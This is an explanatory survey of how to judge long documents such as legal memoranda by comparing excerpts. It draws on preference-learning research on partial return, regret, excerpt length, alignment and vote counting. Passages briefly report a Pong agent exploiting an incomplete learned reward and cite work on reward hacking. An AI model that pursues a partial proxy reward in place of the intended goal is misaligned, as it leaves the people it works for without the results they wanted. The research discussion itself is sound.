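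When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played rallies that never ended. The early clips showed the behaviour of an untrained agent, so the predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the agent pursued that part. Christiano and colleagues conclude that judges need to keep comparing new clips as the agent changes. The same presumably applies to training a model on excerpt verdicts, because comparisons of earlier drafts cover only the faults those drafts had.

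Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. But their tasks were much harder, so these figures don't show which approach would take less time on the same task.

The reward predictor scores every step of a run, including those that no judge saw, because similar situations recur thousands of times in a game. This doesn't mean that a judge can assess a memorandum by reading 1% of it, since ten answers about two memoranda reveal little about the pages that nobody compared. To copy the method, the evaluator would need comparisons from many memoranda, enough to train a predictor that could score every passage of a new one. The quality of a memorandum would also have to be the sum of its passages' scores, as the reward for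 a run in these tasks was the sum of the rewards for its steps.

### Partial return and regret

Judges were told to pick the clip in which better things happened and to consider only what they saw in it. Judges of the Atari games were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For example, it didn't matter if one agent had more lives left. These instructions fit the formula, which adds up only the scores inside each clip. That sum is the clip's *partial return*.

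Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people do not judge clips by their partial return. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash. The second shows a car that was about to crash but ends up with only a scrape. Nothing bad happens in the first clip, so its partial return is higher, but most people would probably say the second shows better driving.

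Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the choices in it fall short of the best that the agent could have done from where it started. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V(start) is the most reward that the agent could still collect from the situation at the start of the clip, and V(end) is the same for the situation at the end. The difference in regret then takes the place of the difference in partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the clip with less regret is more likely to win.

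Suppose a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 1. Suppose also that the first car can no longer stop in time by the end of its clip, and that the second car could not have avoided its scrape.

| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Partial return favours the first clip by one point, and regret favours the second by 100.

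When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues compare the expected result of each action with that of the best action available, so that luck doesn't count. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

The two measures always agree about whole runs that start from the same place, as long as actions have predictable results. If clips cover a run from beginning to end, V(end) for each clip cancels V(start) for the next. The regrets then add up to the best possible total minus the actual total, so the run with less regret has more reward.

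Partial return and regret score clips differently because they count a mistake at different times. Partial return penalizes the clip where the car hits the wall, while regret penalizes the clip where the driver heads for it. If some judges look for bad decisions and others for bad results, they can count the same mistake twice or miss it when they judge a sample of clips.

### Which one people use

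To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves cost a dollar or two. After reading instructions and practising driving the van, the participants each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

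They tested how well each model predicted these preferences by measuring its average cross-entropy loss on answers it had not been fitted to. Always guessing 50–50 gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return reduced the loss to 0.62, and regret reduced it to 0.57. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

Regret is the better model here, but neither predicts individual choices well. Regret's loss is only 0.12 lower than guessing's, so people were often inconsistent, or weighed things that neither model includes. The game was also simple, and the participants knew exactly what everything in it was worth. But Knox and colleagues had made the best route hard to find, which should put regret at a disadvantage because it assumes people can recognise good decisions.

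The choice of model mattered most when there were few preferences to learn from. With fewer than about 100, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than those learned under the partial return model. With about 180 or more, reward functions learned under either model always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to improve the partial return model's results. Without those pairs, that model led to worse driving than moving at random.

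### What comparisons of clips can't reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask what someone could learn from an unlimited number of answers. If judges follow regret, the answers are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. If judges follow partial return, the answers can leave important questions unresolved, two of which matter for documents.

The first is whether longer is better. In a game where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains one point per step and should avoid the goal for as long as possible. But the change raises the totals of two clips of equal length by the same amount, so judges who follow partial return choose as before, and their choices can't be used to tell whether the agent should hurry or delay. Christiano and colleagues avoided the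 problem by giving every run the same length. Memos vary in length, so the problem remains when judges compare half-page passages.

The second is how large the differences are. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning some number of points or losing 10, and the safe choice gives 0. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. Judges who follow partial return and never make mistakes will prefer a win to the safe choice, and the safe choice to a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Judges who make more mistakes on close calls would reveal the difference through how often they disagree. The same problem arose with seven small wins against three large losses, where the choices of perfectly consistent judges didn't show the size of each lead. Judges who follow regret reveal the difference even if they never make mistakes, because they prefer the gamble when the prize is 11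 and the safe choice when it is 9.

### Paragraphs that commit a memorandum

A paragraph can also read well but lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a client is too late to sue for breach of contract but can still sue for negligence. Draft A of a memorandum has an elegant paragraph setting out the contract claim. Draft B has a clumsy one that explains why the contract claim fails and turns to negligence. Every sentence in A's paragraph may be accurate, and a judge who considers only what is on the page could easily prefer it. But it commits the memorandum to a claim that will fail whatever the later sections say. A judge who considers where each paragraph leaves the client will choose B.

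Judging by regret takes more expertise. The lawyer has to know what a good memorandum would include at that point, and so must know the time limits and the facts of the case. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on judges being able to tell good decisions from bad ones, and that people with less expertise are less able to do this. A judge who can't tell will probably judge the paragraph by how well it reads.

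Regret also assumes that whatever follows the clip is as good as possible. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, point out that judges may expect something worse. In their example, one car takes a short road along a cliff edge and another takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a mediocre one. They replace the best possible continuation in the formula with the one the judge expects. In their experiment, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which clips they preferred.

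Other papers account for what happens after a clip in different ways. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip and the value the judge expects after it. Unlike regret, it doesn't subtract the value of the starting position, so a clip can get credit for good work that came before it. *SP3O* (2026) describes a model between partial return and regret that requires less knowledge from the judge than regret does.

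When a memorandum is finished, someone can read the rest of it instead of guessing what comes after the excerpt. The elegant paragraph in draft A did little harm if the draft drops the contract claim two pages later, but a great deal if the recommendation relies on that claim. A judge who sees only the excerpt has to guess the rest from what she expects of the writer, and she may be too generous to a draft that sounds competent.

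There is some support for applying regret to text. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that when people judge a partly finished piece of reasoning, they imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. They cite psychological research on how people imagine alternatives, and report that a training method built on regret improves language models' results on mathematical reasoning and human preference benchmarks. This evidence is indirect, since neither shows how a lawyer judges half a page of a memorandum.

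### Asking judges to judge in a particular way

An evaluator could try telling judges what to look for. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this, again with the delivery game. They displayed the partial return or the regret beside each clip, trained people to calculate either quantity, or changed only the question. In each case they compared the answers with those of a control group.

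| What the researchers did | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Displaying the figure worked, but it requires knowing the true rewards, which would make a judge unnecessary. Training also worked within the same game. When people moved on to a game about a spaceship, those trained to use partial return kept doing so, but training in regret had no measurable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game. They also note that the control group's answers were already close to what regret would predict, which left less room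 for improvement.

The third approach, changing the question people are asked, is the easiest to copy. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but the shift could easily have been chance. The decision-making question also had no clear effect in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places. In that version, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed it for a different model.

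These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so they could easily have missed a modest effect, and none involved text. They still suggest that an evaluator should test a question before relying on it. For example, "Which passage would leave the client in a better position?" sounds like a question about regret, but lawyers judging a memorandum may answer it much as they would answer "Which passage is better?"

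Getting judges to follow a preference model more closely doesn't always improve the learned reward function. People trained to judge by partial return followed it more closely than a control group did, but the reward functions learned from their answers were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the questions that partial return leaves unanswered.

### Comparing whole runs instead

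Comparing whole runs is the simplest way to avoid choosing between partial return and regret, because the two agree there. Most language models learn from comparisons of complete answers, so the problem hardly comes up in their training, but it does come up when an evaluator cuts a long answer into excerpts.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, chose whole runs for this reason. They were testing a way to correct faulty reward functions in simulated tasks such as setting pandemic restrictions and dosing insulin. They used a program in place of human judges and wanted its answers to resemble people's. Judging clips by partial return would have given answers unlike people's, and calculating regret would have taken too much computation in such complex tasks. With whole runs, the program could just add up the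 rewards. But the computer ran out of memory on the 5,760-step insulin runs, so the researchers had to cut each one into three.

Comparing whole runs makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit or blame for the result, a problem called *credit assignment*. In the pandemic task, a single answer covers two 192-step runs and doesn't show which steps mattered. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill suspect this is why their results were noisy. A preference between two short clips narrows the search to a few steps.

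Credit assignment matters to someone who is training a model or who wants to tell a writer which section to fix. The lawyer only has to choose between two memoranda, so she gains little from knowing which paragraph made the difference. She uses excerpts to save reading time, but they force her to decide whether a passage should win for what it says or for how it shapes the rest of the memorandum. She would avoid that problem by comparing whole documents. As a quick precaution, she can read the paragraph that states the legal theory in each draft before she compares anything else.

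## Cutting, pairing and presenting the excerpts

An evaluator comparing excerpts must decide how long they should be, which passages from the two drafts to pair, and how much of the surrounding text to show the judge. Each choice can change the verdict, even with the same drafts and the same judge.

### How long an excerpt should be

Longer excerpts are easier to judge well, but the judge has time for fewer of them. Christiano and colleagues faced this trade-off when they chose the length of their video clips. They found that the reward predictor learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. In the simulated robot tasks, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames.

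Judges needed some time to understand the situation in even a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in that range, and settled on one to two seconds.

They give no timings for different lengths, but an evaluator can easily use the same rule. Suppose a lawyer takes 70 seconds to compare two sentences, 90 seconds for two short paragraphs, 3 minutes for two half-page passages and 6 minutes for two full pages. From half a page upwards, her time grows in proportion to the length. With shorter passages, she spends most of her time working out what the passage is about, so half a page is a sensible length. A doctor can understand one line of a medication list almost at once, so excerpts from a discharge summary can probably be shorter.

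Knox and colleagues tested length more systematically, but with simulated judges. They generated 30 variants of their delivery game and varied the clips from 1 to 20 steps. The simulated judge chose between clips by partial return (the rewards inside the clip) or by regret (how far the choices in the clip fell short of the best available). When it judged by partial return and never made mistakes, longer clips led to much better reward functions, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between length and performance. When it sometimes made mistakes, the correlation fell to 0.51. When it judged by regret, length had little or no effect. One likely reason is that a longer clip shows more of the consequences of each choice, which regret already takes into account.

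Knox and colleagues kept the number of comparisons the same as the clips got longer, so the program judged up to 20 times as much material. Their experiment supports the finding that a longer clip helps more than a shorter one, but it doesn't show that longer clips are worth the extra time.

A study of generated music gives a rough idea of how much information a short excerpt loses. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) collected 300,000 user choices between pairs of 20-second clips from a music generator. They trained a model to predict these choices, and it was right 60% of the time. When they trained it on only 3 to 5 seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell to 56%. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so the model lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

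Cideron and colleagues point out that sound quality stays fairly constant within a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. The fall in accuracy suggests that users also cared about other musical qualities. But no person judged the short excerpts, and musical taste is hard to predict even from the full clips. The researchers' own choices matched the users' in only 60% of 156 comparisons.

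### A formula for the trade-off

*SP3O* describes a way to train an agent directly from comparisons of clips, without a reward predictor, and includes a formula for how clip length affects error. It assumes that a judge values a clip of *L* steps by adding the rewards she sees to a guess about what comes next:

value = rewards in steps 1 to L − 1 + γ^(L−1) × estimated reward from step L onwards

The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward counts 90% as much one step later and 81% as much two steps later. The same discount applies to the rewards inside the clip. The difference between the two clips' values then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. To make her estimate, the judge has to predict what this agent will do after the clip ends.

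Training improves an agent by repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that raises its expected total reward fastest. The main theorem in *SP3O* shows that clips give the same direction as whole runs, and only the size of the adjustment differs, by a constant factor. The theorem requires the clips to come from the agent's current behaviour, with earlier parts of a run sampled more often to match the discount. It also requires the judge's estimate of what follows each clip to be exactly right. This last condition is very demanding, because the judge would have to know exactly how a paragraph affects the rest of a memorandum without reading the rest.

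A second result allows for wrong estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated average value of a clip is no more than

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √( L · ln(2/δ) / N ) + γ^(L−1) · ν

- *L* is the number of steps in each clip.
- *N* is the total number of steps the judge sees.
- δ (delta) is the largest chance that the error exceeds the bound.
- γ is the discount factor.
- ν (nu) is the largest possible error in the judge's estimate of what follows.

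Each step earns between 0 and 1, so 1/(1 − γ) is the most a whole run can earn. The square-root term is the error from seeing only a sample of clips, and it grows with *L* because longer clips mean fewer of them. The ν term is the error from guessing about the future. It shrinks as *L* grows because the guess then concerns rewards that are further away and count for less.

For example, if γ is 0.9, δ is 0.05 and ν is 5, a whole run can earn at most 10, and the judge's estimate can be wrong by half of that.

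| Steps per clip (L) | Error from guessing | Total bound, N = 1,000 | Total bound, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.61 | 5.19 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 3.86 | 2.54 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 3.39 | 1.53 |
| 34 | 0.15 | 3.70 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 4.32 | 1.39 |

The best excerpt length is about 20 steps when the judge can see 1,000 steps in total, which is enough for 25 pairs. When the judge can see 10,000, it is about 34 steps, which is enough for 147 pairs. So a judge with ten times as much time should use most of it to see more excerpts and some of it to see longer ones. The exact length matters little. With 1,000 steps, using excerpts of 34 steps instead of 20 raises the bound only from 3.39 to 3.70.

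These numbers can't be converted into pages. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error will usually be smaller. It also relies on discounting, which gives later parts less weight, but a memorandum's recommendation is no less important for coming on page 18. A longer excerpt still leaves the lawyer less to guess about, but an evaluator would have to measure how quickly her guesses improve as the excerpt gets longer.

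### Tests on robots and toxic sentences

*SP3O* compares a method that learns from clips with three methods that learn from whole runs, using three simulated robots. The clips contained as many steps in total as the pairs of whole runs. As the runs got longer, the clip method's reward per step rose or held steady on every robot, while the whole-run methods got worse in six of nine cases. On the longest runs, at least one of the three clip lengths tested (5, 20 and 50 steps) beat every whole-run method on each robot. In a separate test on one robot, the best clip length increased with the number of steps the judge could see, as the formula predicts.

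A program simulated all the preferences, using information that a reader of an excerpt would not have. It estimated what would follow a clip from the rewards that the agent went on to earn. It also judged each pair 50 times, which showed how close the choice was as well as which clip was better. The robot results therefore show that clips can work well when the judge already has information about what happens next.

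The researchers also trained GPT-J, a language model from 2021, to write less toxic continuations of a prompt. They split the continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, sometimes taking both from the same continuation. An automatic toxicity detector scored each sentence, and the less toxic one in a pair was preferred if the scores differed by at least 0.05. For the same amount of change to the original model, this reduced toxicity more than one method that compared whole continuations, and about as much as another. As continuations got longer, the sentence method reduced toxicity faster and the other two methods reduced it more slowly.

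Toxicity is easy to judge from excerpts because most insults are recognisable without context. So the experiment is good evidence that sentences can stand in for a longer text when the quality being judged shows in single sentences, but weak evidence that they can do so for a legal argument.

### Where to cut

Automatic cutting can also split text in the wrong place. In the GPT-J experiment, the program ended a sentence at every full stop, including the one in "Dr." The researchers thought such errors were too rare to matter, but they would matter in a discharge summary, where the same rule would cut "2.5 mg" in two and leave an excerpt that begins with "5 mg". Legal citations also contain many full stops. Paragraphs, headings and list items make safer boundaries.

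Overlapping excerpts count some of the text twice. For example, Cideron and colleagues scored the sound quality of a 30-second piece by averaging the scores of its first and last 20 seconds, which gives the middle ten seconds double weight. If two excerpts from a memorandum share a paragraph with a serious mistake, the draft may lose two comparisons for one mistake. An evaluator should avoid overlaps unless she has a reason to give the shared text extra weight.

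### Which passages to compare

Pairing excerpts at random can work for a training method that learns from thousands of comparisons. It is wasteful when a lawyer can make only ten comparisons to choose between two drafts, because differences between sections can hide the difference between the drafts.

Suppose draft A scores 6 for its analysis and 1 for its background, and draft B scores 5 and 0. A is one point better in each section, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 73% chance of winning when the judge compares analysis with analysis or background with background. If she compares A's analysis with B's background, A almost always wins, but if she compares A's background with B's analysis, A loses 98% of the time. On average, A wins only 51% of these mismatched comparisons.

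Pairing by position is better if both drafts follow the same template. Hospitals often use fixed headings for discharge summaries, so the fourth section of one will probably match the fourth section of the other. Memos vary more in structure. If draft A opens with a two-page summary of its advice and draft B doesn't, page 6 of A may cover the same material as page 4 of B. Pairing excerpts that are the same percentage of the way through each draft doesn't solve this, since one draft may have three pages on a question that takes up only a paragraph in the other.

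Pairing excerpts by function avoids these problems. The evaluator compares *aligned excerpts*, which do the same job in each draft, wherever they appear. This takes more preparation, but each answer then depends more on the drafts themselves and less on which sections were paired.

### Aligning drafts that are organised differently

*Split and Merge* (2023) introduced PORTIA, an early method for aligning answers, to make LLM judges less sensitive to which answer they saw first. PORTIA splits two answers into segments, aligns segments with similar content and merges them again for the judge. This reduced the effect of order, made weaker models such as the open model Llama 2 more consistent, and allowed cheaper models to replace GPT-4 as judges. However, a consistent judge can still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake in both orders. PORTIA was also designed for LLM judges, not to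 reduce how much a human expert has to read.

Similar content is a useful clue, but two passages can share many words and do different jobs. In a memorandum, the statement of facts and the argument may both describe the same missed deadline. An evaluator can align by function in four steps:

1. List the jobs that the document has to do, using the task and not the drafts. For a discharge summary, these might include giving the diagnosis, explaining changes to medication, listing pending results and setting out the follow-up plan.
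2. Mark every passage in each draft that does each job. A language model can do a first pass, and can label a passage with more than one job.
3. Put the matching passages side by side, keeping enough of each to make sense.
4. Have a person check some of the pairs, and search for anything that appears to be missing from one draft.

The list has to come first. If the evaluator takes it from draft A, she will never look for something that A leaves out.

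Matching passages often differ in length. If A deals with the time limit in one paragraph and B takes a page, cutting B's passage to match may remove the reasoning that makes it better. Showing both in full and letting the judge decide whether the extra text is useful is usually fairer. If both passages are too long, the evaluator can split the topic into smaller questions, such as when the time limit started and whether anything paused it.

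When one draft deals with an issue in one place and the other spreads it over three, the evaluator can put the three pieces together and mark the gaps between them. Joining them makes the scattered draft look better organised than it is, so the judge should assess its organisation separately, perhaps from the headings and an outline.

### Parts without a counterpart

If draft B has a section on negligence and draft A doesn't, the evaluator should first check whether A covers negligence elsewhere. If A doesn't, leaving B's section out of the comparison would hide what may be A's worst fault. Pairing the section with an unrelated passage from A would test the wrong thing, and pairing it with a blank page would encourage judges to reward B for writing more.

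A better question is "Would this memorandum be more useful to the client with this section or without it?" The judge can answer that the section is essential, helpful, unnecessary or harmful. A long discussion of a claim the client can't bring may make a memorandum worse. The evaluator should record these answers separately from the ordinary comparisons, because a missing claim could matter more than every other difference between the drafts.

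This only catches omissions from one draft that the other avoids. The list of jobs will show what both drafts omit. The evaluator should also record how much of each draft has no counterpart in the other. If half of a draft has no counterpart, the ordinary comparisons cover at most the other half.

### How much of the document to show

Showing an excerpt alone takes the least time and works for judging local qualities such as grammar. It works badly when the judge can't tell what the passage is for. This may have happened with the short clips of the game Qbert in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues.

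The evaluator can add the task, a short summary of the draft and the relevant part of the source to each excerpt. A doctor can't check a medication list without the patient's records, and a lawyer may need the client's facts or the case that a paragraph cites. If a language model writes the summaries, it may leave out a contradiction or make a muddled draft sound clear, so someone should check them against the drafts. Both drafts should get summaries of the same length from the same writer.

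The third option is to highlight the excerpt inside the full text, so that the judge can look up whatever she needs. In Song and colleagues' study of machine translation, translators judged one highlighted segment at a time, with the source and the surrounding text available. The segments averaged 32 words for Chinese to English and 72 for English to German, and the documents averaged about 320 and 250 words, so reading the context took little time. With a 20-page memorandum, a judge who reads all the context loses the time that the excerpts were meant to save, but if she doesn't read it all, she may miss something important.

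For a long document, a reasonable compromise is to show the excerpt with a summary and its source, and make the full text available on request. The evaluator should record when judges open the full text. If they open it for most excerpts, the excerpts are probably too short or the summaries leave out too much. Full access also lets impressions from elsewhere in the draft influence the judgment, so the ten answers are less independent than they look.

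### Marking errors side by side

A judge can mark errors in the two passages instead of only choosing between them. In one of the three methods that Song and colleagues tested, translators marked the location, type and severity of each error, and these marks determined the score.

| Result | Marking one at a time | Marking side by side | Choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
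| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Same error marked in the same place, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | Not applicable |
| Same error marked in the same place, English to German | 45% | 79% | Not applicable |
| Time per translation | Baseline | About 20% more | About 60% less |

The largest improvement was in consistency. When two translations contained the same error, translators were much more likely to mark it in both if they saw the translations together. Without a direct comparison, one draft can lose points for a mistake that the judge overlooked in the other. These oversights also explain why marking one translation at a time produced so few ties, since some of the differences it found were probably noise.

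Marking side by side also seems to draw attention to errors of meaning. For Chinese to English, the total number of marked errors fell from 13,275 to 9,779, but major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Part of the rise came from translators reclassifying errors that they had previously labelled as style or terminology. But Song and colleagues also reviewed 50 segments from one system and found many accuracy errors that the translators had missed before. For English to German, the number of major accuracy errors barely changed.

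Comparing two memoranda could help a lawyer in the same way. If one gives a two-year time limit and the other gives three years, she knows to check, but she gets no warning if both give the same wrong limit.

The translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side tasks in 2024, and the same three people judged each translation every time, so practice or memory may account for some of the improvement. The gain in agreement between translators was not statistically significant. The time figures also need care, since Song and colleagues estimated in an earlier version of the paper that choosing alone would cut costs by about a third.

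Marking errors is probably worth the lawyer's extra time when the passage contains facts or law she can check. It leaves a record of why she chose a draft, including any serious error she found. When she mainly cares about clarity, choosing a draft without marking errors should be enough.

### Blinding and order

Judges should not know which system wrote an excerpt, or which draft the evaluator expects to win. The evaluator should remove names and give both excerpts the same font and layout, unless she wants the layout judged too. Even then, if all ten pairs come from the same two drafts, the lawyer may recognise one writer's style after a few pairs and start favouring it. Dividing the pairs among several lawyers or mixing in pairs from other memoranda reduces this problem.

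Each draft should appear on the left about half the time. Otherwise, a judge who tends to pick the left-hand passage will keep favouring the same draft. With an LLM judge, the evaluator can run every comparison in both orders and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes. A human judge will remember the passages, so it is better to randomise the order and show the reversed order to a different judge.

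Adding reversed copies of the data after judging does not remove any bias from the original answers. Knox and colleagues entered each preference twice when training their reward function, once in each order, so that the reward function couldn't learn anything from the order of the clips. But if a judge chose a passage because it was on the left, the reversed copy still records that passage as the winner.

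The evaluator should also make sure judges look at both excerpts. Cideron and colleagues counted a choice only if the user had listened to both clips. They didn't tell users what to value, because they wanted to capture general taste. A lawyer judging half a page needs more guidance, including the client's question and the purpose of the passage.

### Ties and pairs that judges cannot compare

Judges need a way to say that two excerpts are equally good. If they have to choose, their answers to close pairs will be partly random, and a small preference for one writer's style may decide them. Christiano and colleagues note that ties helped the reward predictor as long as they weren't too common. Too many ties make it hard to tell two similar drafts apart. In the translation study, simple choices ranked one pair of systems in the opposite order from both kinds of error marking, although the difference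 was small enough to be due to chance. Judges had called 37% of those comparisons ties.

Song and colleagues offered five answers, from "much better" on one side through "about the same" to "much better" on the other. They deducted one point from a worse translation and two from a much worse one. This captures some of the size of each lead, but not necessarily enough. In the earlier example of seven small wins and three large losses, the worse draft still wins 7 to 6 if judges call the large leads "much better" and the small ones "better".

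"Cannot compare" should be a separate answer from "equal", because it means the judge lacks information. Christiano and colleagues discarded such answers, as did Knox and colleagues. Discarding them is riskier with documents, because the passages a lawyer can't judge out of context are often the ones that depend most on the rest of the argument, and the remaining sample would consist of the easy parts. The evaluator should show the lawyer more of the surrounding text and ask again. If she still can't choose, the evaluator should report the pair as unresolved and note which section it came from.

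## Choosing how many excerpts to compare, and which

The lawyer can treat each pair of excerpts as one vote and choose the draft with more votes. How often this works depends on how many pairs she compares and on the *agreement rate*, the share of pairs in which she prefers the excerpt from the draft she would choose after reading both in full.

### Majority votes

Suppose the agreement rate is 60% and the excerpts are independent. The chance that exactly *k* of *n* excerpts favour the right draft is

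C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With nine excerpts, the right draft needs at least five. The chances of five, six, seven, eight and nine are 25.1%, 25.1%, 16.1%, 6.0% and 1.0%, so the majority is right about 73% of the time. The same sum for other cases gives:

| Agreement rate | 1 excerpt | 3 excerpts | 9 excerpts | 25 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
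| 70% | 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |

At an agreement rate of 60%, going from nine excerpts to 25 adds 12 points of accuracy but takes nearly three times as much reading. Staying at nine and raising the agreement rate to 70%, perhaps with better-aligned excerpts, adds 17 points with no extra reading. An odd number of excerpts is better than the next even number. If the lawyer compares ten pairs and tosses a coin when they split five to five, she is right exactly as often as with nine.

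The bottom row of the table shows that when the method is biased, so that excerpts favour the worse draft more often than the better one, comparing more excerpts makes the wrong verdict more likely. This can easily happen. In the earlier example of seven small wins and three large losses, a random excerpt favours the better draft only 30% of the time. A judge who compares three of the ten pairs is right 18% of the time. With five pairs she is right 8% of the time, and with seven or more she is never right. She can't detect this bias from the votes alone, because a biased sample produces the same large majorities as a good one.

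### Ten excerpts that are worth three

Excerpts from the same two documents are not really independent. For example, an average agreement rate of 60% across many pairs of documents might come from a rate of 80% for half the pairs and 40% for the other half. Nine excerpts per pair would then give the right verdict 62% of the time, and 25 would give it only 58%, because the extra excerpts make the verdict nearly certain to be right for the first half but more likely to be wrong for the second.

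Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when one excerpt's result says nothing about another's and 1 when all the excerpts from a document give the same result. If each result has variance σ², the average of *n* results has variance

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of *m* independent results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent excerpts that *n* correlated ones are worth:

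effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, ten excerpts provide as much information as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent excerpts. Twenty provide as much as 3.0, and no number of excerpts provides more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. If the correlation is that high, the lawyer therefore learns most of what random excerpts of two memoranda can show from the first few. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and an evaluator would have to estimate ρ from earlier comparisons of similar documents.

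*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to judges instead of excerpts. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Adding more LLM judges to the same ten excerpts is therefore unlikely to help much.

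The formula describes averages and doesn't translate exactly into majority votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that even for averages it is exact only when all the errors have the same variance. In the example with agreement rates of 80% and 40%, ρ is 0.17, so 25 excerpts are equivalent to five independent ones. A majority vote of five independent excerpts would be right 68% of the time, but a majority vote of the 25 is right only 58% of the time. The effective number is a good guide to spending a budget, but it can overstate how reliable a single verdict is.

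### More documents or more excerpts of each

The lawyer has only two drafts, but an evaluator who is comparing two AI systems can choose between more documents and more excerpts of each. If every comparison cost the same, she should take one excerpt from each pair of documents. But a judge also has to learn the facts of each new case. If that takes time *d*, and each comparison takes time *e*, the most efficient number of excerpts per pair of documents is

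√( (d / e) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

If a lawyer needs 12 minutes to learn a case and 3 minutes per comparison, and ρ is 0.3, this gives √(4 × 2.33), or about three comparisons per case. The table shows what she could do in ten and a half hours.

| Excerpts per pair of documents | Pairs of documents | Comparisons | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 56 |
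| 10 | 15 | 150 | 41 |

With ten excerpts from each pair, she makes 150 comparisons and learns slightly less than she would from 42 comparisons of different documents.

Research on machine translation supports judging short excerpts from many documents rather than long excerpts from a few. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) used existing ratings by professional translators to simulate evaluations with a budget of 900 sentence ratings. Scores for the translation systems were more accurate when only three consecutive sentences were rated per document, which allowed more documents to be covered, probably because quality varied by document. The systems came close to human translators on some documents and fell far behind on others, and they tended to do badly on the same ones. Comparisons were also more accurate when the same sentences were rated for every system, which supports pairing aligned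 excerpts.

Judging a new passage is usually a better use of time than judging the same passage twice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. An evaluator still needs two judges to rate some of the same passages to measure how well they agree.

The argument for more excerpts per document is that judges speed up, but the evidence on how soon is mixed. *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) reports that people judging search results took a median of 15 seconds per result when they judged 8 or 32 results per topic, and 9 seconds when they judged 128. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reports a much earlier speed-up for long summaries. Judges who checked them clause by clause took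 a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses and 41 seconds per clause overall. Checking a memorandum against its sources is more like checking summaries than judging search results, so a single excerpt per document is probably too few.

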